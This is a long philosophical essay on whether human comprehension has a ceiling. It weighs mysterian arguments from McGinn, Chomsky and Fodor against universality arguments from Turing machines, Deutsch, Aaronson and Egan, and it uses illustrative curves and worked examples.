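# Does the Human Brain Set a Ceiling on Comprehension, and Does Comprehension Grow with Intelligence?

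## What it would mean for human comprehension to have a ceiling

A ceiling on comprehension is a limit on what a mind can understand that no amount of time, teaching or effort removes. Other animals appear to have one. No dog, for example, will ever follow a proof about prime numbers. Philosophers of mind, physicists, psychologists and AI researchers have all asked whether humans have one too. Some expect minds greater than ours to understand things that no human ever could. Others hold that a mind able to reason abstractly can understand whatever any mind can, so greater intelligence adds speed and memory but doesn't make any new subject understandable.

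Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, by the blogger Tim Urban, describes two camps in the dispute. Urban's own camp pictures intelligence as a staircase, with humans somewhere in the middle and chimpanzees a couple of steps below. Urban says a chimpanzee not only cannot build a skyscraper but cannot understand that humans built it, because it takes anything huge for a part of nature. Humans would be in the same position relative to a species two steps above them. An earlier post of Urban's about AI, quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), describes a machine near the top of the staircase. It would be to humans what humans are to ants, and could spend years trying to teach them the simplest part of what it knows without success.

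Urban's main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose a group of chimpanzees lived for a million years, and the best human teachers spent all that time teaching them quantum mechanics, hoping they would one day build a working particle accelerator on their own. Urban thinks they never would. Since humans and chimpanzees are very similar species, Urban reasons, there ought to be something that humans could never understand either, however long they were taught.

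The other camp believes that once a species can compute in the general way that human brains do, a good enough teacher could explain anything to it, given time. Urban links this view to the physicist David Deutsch, who is a little more guarded in Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*: "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery." Martin Rees, another British physicist, challenged this optimism at a meeting that the same article describes. Urban is drawn to the idea, because it seems natural that a very clever human with a million years and superintelligent teachers would eventually understand anything, but he has doubts when he thinks about the chimpanzees again.

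The million-year lesson is a well-designed test because it rules out lack of time and lack of teaching as explanations for failure. But it only tells us about humans if they are like chimpanzees in the relevant way, which the other camp denies. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans have conceptual tools, built up over generations, that let them describe any future intelligence at least in physical and computational terms, while chimpanzees have nothing comparable for describing humans. This reply weakens the skyscraper example more than the quantum mechanics example, because people who came across an incomprehensible structure would probably suspect that something had built it, even if they never worked out how.

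### Three claims behind the two camps

The dispute is hard to follow partly because people conflate three claims. The human-ceiling claim is that humans can never comprehend some things that another kind of mind could. The threshold claim is that comprehension stops increasing at some level of intelligence, which humans have already passed. The growth claim is that comprehension keeps rising as intelligence rises.

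The human-ceiling claim and the threshold claim contradict each other. If humans have passed the point where comprehension stops growing, no other mind can comprehend anything that humans can't. But someone who rejects the threshold claim doesn't have to believe that comprehension grows endlessly with intelligence. It might stop growing at a level somewhat above the human one, in which case humans would have a ceiling and very intelligent machines would not.

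The claim that comprehension grows with intelligence proves a human ceiling only if "comprehends more" means "comprehends things the other mind could never reach." A quick student may grasp in a week what takes a classmate a year. After a month the quick student comprehends more, but the classmate has not hit a ceiling. So a person can believe both that comprehension at any given date rises with intelligence and that every mind past the threshold could eventually comprehend the same things.

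In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram takes roughly this mixed view. He argues that, beyond a low threshold, computing systems can generally produce behavior as sophisticated as computation ever gets, so a bigger brain gains nothing on that measure. But brains do something more specific. They look for regularities that let them reach a result without simulating every step, and a bigger brain could hold more of these regularities in mind at once. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram wonders whether a larger brain could handle millions. It remains open whether such a brain would comprehend anything that humans could not work through in pieces.

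### Defining intelligence and comprehension

Writers on this subject often leave "intelligence" undefined. David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, defends the human-ceiling claim at length but declines in a footnote to say exactly what the word means. Sloss and Fezer (2020) wrote *Intelligence Primer* to explain the term because its overuse had confused them. Here it means the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems across many subjects. This excludes narrow, instinctive abilities, such as those of migrating birds and of octopuses that make a ball out of two coconut shells, which Urban also sets aside. Without some such restriction, minds could not be ranked on a single scale. Even with it, a single scale is an assumption, and Wolpert expects future organisms to have new kinds of cognitive ability as well as more of the familiar kind.

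Comprehension means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and see what follows. This is close to what several philosophers mean by understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) points out that having the right explanation is not enough, since a person might have memorized it. Correct prediction is not enough either. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. Scientists would be glad to have it but would still want to know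 how the predictions came about.

People often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they don't, so the feeling of understanding is a poor test of whether someone understands. A better test is to ask what would happen if the situation changed. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats success with such what-if questions as a key sign of scientific understanding. Krenn and colleagues use a related test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

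Krenn and colleagues also propose that a machine that truly understands something will be able to pass that understanding on to a human expert. If "understanding" required this, no machine could ever understand something that humans cannot, and Urban's staircase would be wrong by definition. The definition used here does not include this requirement, so it leaves the question open.

Comprehension also comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it. This counts as understanding in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. Wei's logic represents such standards as numbered levels, from minimal understanding at level 1 to an ideal understanding that satisfies every finite level. A ceiling could therefore take two forms. Humans might be unable to reach even level 1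 in some subject, like Urban's chimpanzees, or they might reach level 1 in every subject but never understand certain things as well as a greater mind would. Evidence that humans understand a subject only shallowly supports only the second, weaker form.

### What kind of limit, and on whom

It is also unclear what a person who reached such a limit would lack. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish representational access, the ability to build an accurate theory of some part of the world, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of what the theory says. They are responding to philosophers who argue for cognitive closure, the idea that a kind of mind may be unable to form the concepts a true theory needs.

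Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Almost nobody can picture one, but its edges are easy to count. An ordinary cube has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners, and three edges meet at each corner. Every edge joins two corners, so the cube has 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges. A tesseract has one more dimension, so it has 16 corners with four edges at each, which makes 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. The same reasoning gives 80 edges for a five-dimensional cube.

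Someone who follows this can explain why the answer is 32 and extend the method to a new case. By the definition above, they comprehend at least this fact about the tesseract, even without a mental picture of it. So the common inability to picture what a theory describes, such as a four-dimensional cube or curved space-time, is weak evidence for a ceiling on comprehension.

Imaginative understanding may be more trainable than it seems. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed students pairs of wireframe shapes in virtual reality. One shape in each pair turned rigidly and the other deformed as it turned, and the students had to pick the rigid one. When they could move their heads, five students chose correctly about 97% of the time with ordinary cubes and about 90% of the time with four-dimensional cubes (tesseracts). The difference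 in accuracy was not statistically significant, but five people are far too few to show that there was none, and the students were slower with the tesseracts. The researchers call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because they found no evidence that the students fully experienced four dimensions.

An older experiment was more suggestive. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) describes five adults who practiced finding their way through a four-dimensional maze and pointing back to where they had started. They improved quickly for about 20 trials, leveled off for roughly 160, and then improved again. A researcher who had stopped halfway through this plateau might well have reported a ceiling. Ogmen and colleagues caution that people can solve this task without picturing the maze in four dimensions, so the late improvement does not prove that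 anyone learned to do so.

It also matters whose comprehension we mean. A bare mind is a brain working alone, and an extended mind is a brain working with writing, instruments, computers and other people. No climate scientist can model the planet's climate without such help. Boudry and colleagues think it probable that no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, while the scientific community as a whole does. One could object that the community does not grasp the explanation in the sense defined here, because nobody in it sees how all the pieces fit together. Urban's claim is explicitly about "even the smartest group of humans," with unlimited time and explanation, so showing that one unaided person would fail does little to support it.

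Finally, a limit can be hard or soft. Boudry and colleagues compare a hard limit to a wall and a soft one to a swamp, where each advance takes more effort than the last but no particular step is impossible. A soft limit is not strictly a ceiling, because more effort always gets a person further. But a civilization with finite money and lifetimes might have trouble telling which kind of limit it faced.

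### Comprehension as a curve

Graphing the rival claims makes the disagreement more precise. Let x be a mind's intelligence and C be everything that mind could comprehend with unlimited time and the best teaching. Then two minds that differ in C have different ceilings.

If the threshold claim is right, the graph is a step. C stays near zero until x reaches a critical value, then jumps to everything there is to comprehend and stays there. If growth is unbounded, C may rise steadily, as in C = x, or ever more slowly, as in C = ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The remaining possibility is saturation, in which C keeps rising but approaches a maximum. The simplest formula with that shape is C = x/(x + 1). These formulas are illustrations, and nobody has derived them from data.

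| Intelligence x | Step at x = 1 | Steady growth, C = x | Slowing growth, C = ln(1 + x) | Saturation, C = x/(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

For the step and saturation, a value of 1 means everything there is to comprehend. The growth curves have no such total, so their values are amounts rather than shares.

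Under saturation, minds with x = 1, 10 and 100 comprehend 50%, 91% and 99% of everything. Going from 1 to 10 adds 41 percentage points, going from 10 to 100 adds 8, and another tenfold increase would add less than one. Comprehension never stops rising, and every mind has a ceiling that some greater mind exceeds. Yet a mind at x = 100 is missing only 1% of the whole, so it could understandably believe the threshold claim. We can't determine from the formula where humans are, but if they are at x = 1, half of everything is out of their reach.

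The top rows of the table show why evidence from less intelligent minds cannot settle the matter. When x is small, x + 1 is close to 1, so x/(x + 1) is close to x. The saturating curve is 1% below the straight line at x = 0.01 and 9% below it at x = 0.1, but at x = 100 the two differ by a factor of 101. If every nonhuman species were below x = 0.05, a researcher would have to measure animal comprehension to within about 5% to notice any bend, and comprehension has no agreed unit. The step fits the same data about as well if all the animals are below the critical value and their comprehension, in the demanding sense of grasping why, is close to zero.

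Humans are more intelligent than any other species, but nobody can say what share of everything they comprehend, because that would require knowing what they are missing. Wolpert faces the same problem when classifying species by whether they have all the abilities needed to apprehend physical reality. Every other species lacks some of these abilities, since human science contains things that none of its members can understand, but nobody can tell whether humans have them all.

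The horizontal axis is no better defined. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as summarized on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that people misjudge distances along it. Measured by number of neurons or by the evolutionary work required, the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense, and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. If so, comparisons among people cover only a narrow part of the axis and can show at most how steep the curve is there. The choice of unit also changes the curve's shape. If C = x is plotted against the number of times x has doubled, the straight line becomes an exponential curve. Determining whether comprehension keeps growing or levels off would require a mind far more intelligent than a human one, and a way for humans to score what it understands and they do not.

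## The argument that evolved minds are closed to some truths

The most common argument for a human ceiling starts from biology. Edge's *Mysterianism* gives a plain version of it. Even the brightest dog will never master arithmetic, and an owl knows nothing about the anatomy of the field mouse it eats. Human minds are products of evolution too, so they should have limits of their own. The argument has three steps:

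1. Every other evolved mind that we know of is closed to some truths.
2. The human mind evolved as well.
3. So the human mind is probably closed to some truths.

People who accept this conclusion are often called mysterians. Few of their critics dispute the first two steps. But this is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on whether the similarity it relies on is relevant to the conclusion. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, gives the example of two books with covers of a similar color. If one is worth reading, we can't infer that the other is too, because the color of a cover has no bearing on the quality of a book. So we need to know whether a shared evolutionary origin has any bearing on what a mind can comprehend.

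Demircioglu compares the argument to an inference by the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noticed that other planets resemble Earth in some ways, such as being lit by the sun, and concluded that they might have life on them. Reid's observation only made life elsewhere worth taking seriously. Read this way, the comparison with animals shows only that a human ceiling is possible. Many mysterians think a ceiling is likely or even certain, but they need further premises to show that.

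The first step can also look stronger than it is because the word "limits" covers more than ceilings on comprehension. *Cognitive Closure Generalized* proposes a "law of biological closure," under which every organism is built to know some things and not others. The paper's many examples include the narrowness of the visual field and the unreliability of memory. These are real limits, but people can turn around to see what is behind them, and forgetting most of last year doesn't make any subject impossible to understand. The dog that can't learn arithmetic is a much better example of a ceiling on comprehension.

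### Why a mind's structure might exclude some truths

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which humans could solve in principle, and mysteries, which they could not. How heredity works was an unsolved problem before the structure of DNA was discovered, but never a mystery. Vlerick (2014) explains in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that Chomsky believes humans do science with an innate "science-forming faculty," an idea that closely parallels his theory that children can learn a language from scanty evidence because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can look like. The same constraints make other possible grammars unlearnable. Chomsky expects the science-forming faculty to work similarly, so alien scientists with a different faculty could find true theories that humans never will.

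The comparison with language supports Chomsky's argument less than it first appears to. Vlerick points out that humans could not acquire an alien language the way young children acquire their first language. But a linguist might still work out its grammar slowly, with pencil and paper. If science is like this, theories that don't suit our innate faculty would take longer to reach, but we could still reach them.

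The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument doesn't depend on evolution at all:

1. Any mind that can learn or believe things has some built-in structure. (Bricks have none, and they don't learn.)
2. Built-in structure constrains what a mind can believe.
3. So every mind is closed to some significant truths.

If this argument is right, aliens and machines have ceilings on comprehension too. But minds can't necessarily be ranked so that each understands everything the minds below it do, because two minds with different structures might each grasp things that the other cannot.

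Vlerick rejects the move from the second step to the third, because a constraint on how a mind represents things need not limit which things it can represent. One creature might locate a point by its coordinates, and another by dividing space into smaller and smaller squares. Even if neither can use the other's method, both can find the same point with equal precision.

A restricted format sometimes shuts out a truth and sometimes doesn't, as ways of writing numbers show. Binary notation has only two digits, yet it can express every whole number. Decimals of finite length can't express 1/3 exactly, although in base 3 it is simply 0.1. Fodor would have to show which case the human mind resembles. His theory that people are born with all their basic concepts and can only recombine them would help, because a true science that needed some other basic concept would then be out of reach. But the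 theory implies that Aristotle was born with the building blocks for thinking about protons and computers, which Vlerick finds very implausible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker bases his argument on natural selection. As Boudry and colleagues summarize it, selection tends to produce quick, adequate solutions to problems in an organism's immediate surroundings, and it doesn't favor abilities that use many resources without helping reproduction. Our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe, so we shouldn't expect our brains to be able to. McGinn similarly thinks that an all-knowing animal is logically possible but would require too many resources to evolve.

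This reasoning also predicts failure where humans have succeeded. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens noted that human brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. Human biology has changed little since then, yet the forecast was wrong. McGinn concedes in a footnote that useful abilities have by-products, including a lot of knowledge that nobody needs for survival, and that other areas have to be judged case by case. I think this concession greatly weakens the argument, because how far the by-products extend is what the two camps disagree about.

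The opposite argument is no more convincing. Some optimists argue that brains that use so much energy would never have evolved if they had not made the world intelligible, but our ancestors needed to understand only a small part of the world to survive.

### McGinn's case from consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn names some truths he thinks are out of reach, while Chomsky and Fodor don't offer a way to tell which ones are. *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) introduced the term cognitive closure. A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended far enough to grasp the property or understand the theory. McGinn argues that humans are closed to whatever explains how the brain produces consciousness.

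McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why experiences occur. There seem to be two ways to look for P, introspection and observation of the brain. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observation shows us only objects and processes in space, and McGinn can't think of anything we might see there that would make clear why an experience occurs.

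Scientists often infer things they can't observe, so they might be able to infer P. McGinn replies that such inferences stay close to the observations that prompt them. For example, people arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining a much smaller version of the objects they could see. He argues that explaining physical observations of the brain requires only more physical properties. Since the explanation doesn't require consciousness, it doesn't require P either, so research on the brain will never lead to P.

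In a 1993 book, McGinn added a conjecture about human understanding in general, with the awkward name "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings." It gives the following argument:

1. Humans can understand only what they can represent as basic parts combined under laws.
2. Some aspects of the world, including consciousness, can't be represented in that way.
3. So humans can't understand them.

Physics, linguistics and geometry all fit the first premise. Grammar, for instance, combines words into sentences. But an experience of yellow doesn't seem to be made of neurons the way a sentence is made of words. Pinker is sympathetic to this argument, and suggests that the self and free will are puzzling for the same reason.

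The first premise is a generalization from a few sciences, and Vlerick doubts that it applies to statistical ones such as economics, climate science and epidemiology. He also notes that Kant thought humans could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Someone who trusted Kant's account would have concluded that humans could not conceive of relativity.

The earlier argument, about introspection and perception, also has a gap. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) reconstructs it as the claim that neither introspection nor perception can explain how consciousness is related to the natural world, and therefore we can't know. But two sources of evidence can together reveal what neither reveals alone. Someone with both a thermometer and a pressure gauge can discover that the pressure of a sealed gas rises with its temperature, which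 neither instrument would show alone. McGinn could fairly answer that this is only a correlation, and that explaining it took the concept of a molecule. Still, physicists did come up with that concept. To complete the argument, McGinn would have to show that no concept prompted by brain observations and reports of experience together could be P. His main support for this is that nobody can imagine what such a concept would be.

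The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that scientists are already developing the right sort of concepts for explaining consciousness. McGinn says an explanation would need a level of description between experience and the brain's hardware. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a hostile review of McGinn's essays, Dennett replies that this is an excellent description of the "software" level used in cognitive science, which McGinn hardly looked at. Many philosophers doubt that software explains why there is any experience at all. But McGinn claims that no human theory could succeed, and he can't establish that without examining the candidates.

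Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, that wouldn't mean comprehension grows with intelligence. He says our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts of the brain and consciousness from perception and introspection. His later list of principles in *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) includes "Intelligibility is a matter of cognitive endowment," meaning that how hard something is for us to understand depends on how our minds are built, and may have little to do with how complicated it is.

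In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, Kuhn describes how McGinn has recently developed this idea. McGinn considers consciousness an objectively easy problem because it evolved early and exists in simple animals. Language is rarer and more complex, yet humans understand it better. McGinn attributes the difference to a blind spot in the human mind. If he is right, a more intelligent species with the same blind spot would be equally baffled by consciousness, and a less intelligent species without the blind spot might not be.

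McGinn also distinguishes relative closure, where some kinds of mind could solve a problem and others could not, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could solve it. Arithmetic is relatively closed, because humans can do it and armadillos can't. McGinn leaves open which kind applies to consciousness but says he wouldn't be surprised if it were absolute. If it is, his main example doesn't support the human-ceiling claim, which requires that some other mind could understand what humans can't.

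### Whether animals are a fair comparison

McGinn illustrates his definition by suggesting that humans may be unable to understand some theories, just as monkeys can't understand electrons. Dennett objects that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons either, so the monkey "isn't baffled, not even a little bit." But humans do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett thinks McGinn should produce a real creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

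Some evidence supports treating humans as a special case. According to Scientific American's *Can Animals Acquire Language?*, children ask "why?" by the age of three at the latest, and no animal has ever asked anything. Demircioglu allows that an animal might wonder without words what is causing a smell, but that is very different from wondering about electrons.

Dennett also has a weaker argument. Chomsky and Fodor accept that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, and Dennett asks why these would not include the sentences that best explain consciousness. But an infinite collection can leave things out, as the even numbers leave out the odd ones. A person can also understand every sentence of a long proof without seeing why the result is true.

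The philosopher Uriah Kriegel makes a more careful version of the objection, which Bevandić describes in detail. Kriegel argues that understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. Anyone who understands "What is John's weight?" knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer, even if a wrong one, and that "yes" would not. Similarly, people with no idea what would solve the problem of consciousness don't fully understand the problem. McGinn therefore faces a dilemma, because if humans understand the problem, they can understand its possible solutions, and if they don't, they have no basis for calling it insoluble.

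Kriegel's principle works better for facts than for explanations. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A bright child can understand the question of whether this is true and know that the answer must be yes or no, but understanding why it is true takes mathematics that most adults never learn. Comprehension, as defined here, means grasping why something is true, so a person can understand a question and be told the correct answer without comprehending it. Demircioglu replied to Kriegel directly in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017). Bevandić reports a similar example from Demircioglu, in which a child can ask where something is but be unable to follow an answer that involves the theory of relativity.

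Demircioglu's main reply is that animals can be cognitively closed in two ways. In linguistic closure, an animal can't grasp something because it can't understand questions about it. In non-linguistic closure, questions have nothing to do with it. Color-blind animals don't miss the redness of an apple because they are unable to ask about it. This allows Demircioglu to restate the analogy:

1. Animals are closed to some properties for reasons unrelated to their ability to understand questions.
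2. Humans are similar to animals in the relevant way.
3. So humans may be closed to some properties even though they can ask about them.

Dennett and Kriegel's objection doesn't apply to this version, but the example is about perception rather than comprehension. A color-blind scientist can explain how the eye responds to different wavelengths and predict which objects other people will call red. That scientist comprehends color vision, even if they are missing something by never having seen red. To support a ceiling on comprehension, Demircioglu would need an animal that is closed to an explanation for reasons unrelated to language. A clear case is hard to find. Dogs can't do arithmetic, but they also lack language, and we can't easily tell how much of the failure is due to that.

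Thomas Nagel suggested a better comparison in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or the general theory of relativity, but they would still have a language, ask questions and know a good deal about the world. Nagel asks us to imagine a whole species like this, with nobody more capable around. A philosopher among them who suspected that there were truths none of them could ever understand would be right, even though no one in the species could say what those truths were.

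These imaginary people are close to what Dennett asked for, although he wanted a real case. They show that having a language and asking questions may not be enough to understand everything. But Nagel stipulates that their condition is permanent, whereas ordinary nine-year-olds grow up. He also doesn't specify what holds them back. They might learn slowly, or have trouble keeping enough steps in mind at once. In that case, their limit would be soft, because more time and better notation might eventually get them to Maxwell's equations.

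Supporters of the threshold claim can reply without contradiction that the threshold lies somewhere above a mental age of nine. But they then need to say what ordinary adults have that Nagel's people lack, and why a mind would never need anything more.

### "Hard to grasp" and "no theory possible"

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accuse McGinn of confusing a lack of representational access with a lack of imaginative understanding. McGinn claims that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but they argue that his only evidence is that the subject is bewildering. In the 1993 book, for example, McGinn says that the head "spins in theoretical disarray."

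Either kind of failure can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the center of the universe, is easy enough to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet even physicists find it baffling that a particle can be in a superposition of two locations. Vlerick and Boudry think scientists might likewise be able to use a theory of consciousness correctly even if it never feels right to anyone.

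I think the charge is about half right. It fits the passages that Vlerick and Boudry quote from the 1993 book, but it is less fair to the 1989 paper, where McGinn thinks we would stop being puzzled if God handed us P "on a plate." In that paper, he holds that we are bewildered because we lack a concept. Consciousness also differs from quantum mechanics because philosophers are puzzled by the lack of an agreed theory, whereas physicists are puzzled by a theory they have. Even so, Vlerick and Boudry have found the weak point in McGinn's argument that humans could never acquire the concept. He relies heavily on the fact that no property of the brain we can imagine seems to explain consciousness. Before the twentieth century, people could have said much the same about a particle being in two places.

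Vlerick and Boudry don't claim to have shown that humans can understand everything, and their reply leaves room for a ceiling on comprehension. Scientists might be able to explain consciousness without picturing how it arises, just as people can explain why a tesseract has 32 edges. But they might instead find a true theory and still not comprehend consciousness, because the theory's equations, like the particle physics oracle, gave correct predictions without anyone seeing why.

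### Could anyone detect a ceiling from below?

A mystery that human minds cannot solve looks, to the people working on it, just like a problem that nobody has solved yet. McGinn admits that the long failure to explain consciousness is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive" evidence that humans cannot explain it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely humans were to have succeeded by now if success was possible.

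Let p be the probability we give to closure before considering the failure to solve the problem, and let s be the probability that humans would already have solved it if they were able to. Since a closed problem always stays unsolved, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of closure after the failure as p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)). Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%. The failure then raises the probability of closure to 53% if s is 90%, to 18% if s is 50%, and to only 11% if s is 10%. The two sides would therefore have to argue about s. Boudry and colleagues say that scientific inquiry into such problems has only just begun, which implies that s is low. McGinn could point out that philosophers have worked on the relation between mind and body for centuries. But for most of that time they could not observe a working brain, so I would also put s fairly low.

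Earlier predictions of closure have a poor record. John Locke thought that humans would never understand what makes matter solid, because all our ideas of matter come from our senses. McGinn borrows this style of reasoning from Locke while acknowledging that Locke now seems to have been wrong about physics. But the predictions that people have been able to check are mostly the ones that failed. If Locke had been right, we would still have no explanation of solidity, and we couldn't be certain that we would never find one.

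This makes the general claim that humans are closed to some truths very difficult to test. No number of scientific discoveries would refute it, because the closed truths could always be among those not yet discovered. Nobody can give an example of a closed truth and explain it, either, because anyone who understood the explanation would show that the truth wasn't closed. Claims about particular subjects are easier to refute. If people came to understand how the brain produces consciousness, McGinn would be wrong about consciousness, but Chomsky and Fodor could still be right that other truths are closed to humans.

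Showing that a particular subject is closed is much harder. Boudry and colleagues say McGinn would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works, and why the two don't match. They see a paradox, since McGinn seems to need more knowledge of consciousness than his own view allows.

I don't think it is a true paradox, because people can sometimes prove that something is impossible without being able to do it. In 1837 the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. He needed exact descriptions of the permitted moves and the goal, and he used algebra, which is not one of the moves. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* raises the hope that people could identify the limits of their minds from within and set aside the problems beyond them. To do this as Wantzel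 did, they would need a complete list of the ways humans can form concepts, including any they might develop later with new tools, and nobody has anything close to such a list.

A mind greater than a human one could detect a human ceiling more easily than humans could. Humans can tell that dogs don't understand arithmetic because humans understand it themselves, can check what the dogs do, and can try to teach them. A greater mind could test humans in the same way. For example, it could use a theory to make predictions that people could verify, then try to teach them why the predictions came true. If the teaching kept failing, that would be evidence of a ceiling but not proof, because the teacher might be bad at explaining or the students might need more time.

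## The argument that a mind able to reason abstractly can understand anything

The optimists' main argument comes from computer science. Computers differ enormously in speed and memory, but with enough time and memory, almost any of them could carry out any calculation that another can, because even a very simple machine can be built to do every possible calculation. If minds work the same way, humans may already be able to understand anything that any other mind could.

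### How one machine can imitate every other

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine simple enough to reason about exactly. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies either that the machine stops or what it writes in the square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

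For example, three rules are enough to add 1 to a number in binary. The head starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0, it writes 1 and stops. If it reads a blank, it also writes 1 and stops. Starting with 1011 (eleven), it turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

That machine does only one job. Turing discovered that a table of rules can be written as a list of symbols, so another machine can read it from a tape. A universal Turing machine starts with a tape containing a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input. It finds the rule that fits the other machine's current state and symbol, carries it out, records the new state and repeats. Its own table never changes, yet it can do the work of any Turing machine. The table can also be short. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described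 a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 28 entries.

It follows that any two universal machines can imitate each other. One may take far longer, but neither can do a calculation that the other can't. Computer scientists call a system with this ability Turing complete, and some unlikely systems have it. The writer Gwern's reading list on the subject, *‘computability’ directory*, includes papers on the strategy game Civilization and the image format JPEG XL.

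Machines below the threshold have limits. A finite automaton has states and rules but no tape to write on. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether every opening bracket in a line has a matching closing bracket. The line might begin with anything from zero to ten opening brackets. That makes eleven cases, so at least two must leave the machine in the same state. If the rest of the line is the same in both cases, the machine will give the same answer, and for some endings that answer will be wrong in one of them. More time doesn't help. Adding states only lets the machine handle longer lines before it fails, while adding a tape removes the limit.

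### From machines to minds

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the idea that future AIs will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to dogs. He says the same kind of analogy would wrongly predict machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, when in fact every machine past a certain threshold can simulate every other. Aaronson accepts that a mind might run ten thousand times as fast as ours. One day of its thinking would match about 27 years of human thinking, and we could understand its history only by "playing it in extreme slow motion." His argument weakens Urban's picture of intelligence as a staircase by giving an example of a staircase with a top step, but it leaves open whether minds are on a staircase like that.

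In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science fiction writer says humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He says his Amiga 500 from 1988 could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Egan suspects something similar is true of minds and what they can understand. He says billion-year-old aliens would know a lot that we don't, but we could understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook."

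A reader of the interview replied that intelligence seems to depend more on software than on hardware. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same computers, but Rybka's rating was about 400 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 91% of the points in a match. Egan could answer that a chess program with unlimited time could search every line of play, so Rybka is only more efficient. But that answer works for chess because exhaustive search can solve it, and nobody knows of a search guaranteed to produce understanding.

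Deutsch makes the strongest claim of the three, and his argument has separate parts for hardware and software. In *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that brains are Turing complete, so their hardware limits them only in speed and memory, and technology can increase both. He also considers whether some minds might have a special part that ours lack, perhaps for mathematical insight. Such a part could affect the rest of a brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the right signals could replace it.

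This last step relies on the principle that a universal computing device can simulate every physical process, which Michael Nielsen calls the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle in *Interesting problems*. The principle is a claim about physics and, unlike Turing's result about machines, remains unproved.

The software part is about explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, Deutsch responds to Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if Rees means our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that no amount of added computing would help, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the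 supernatural."

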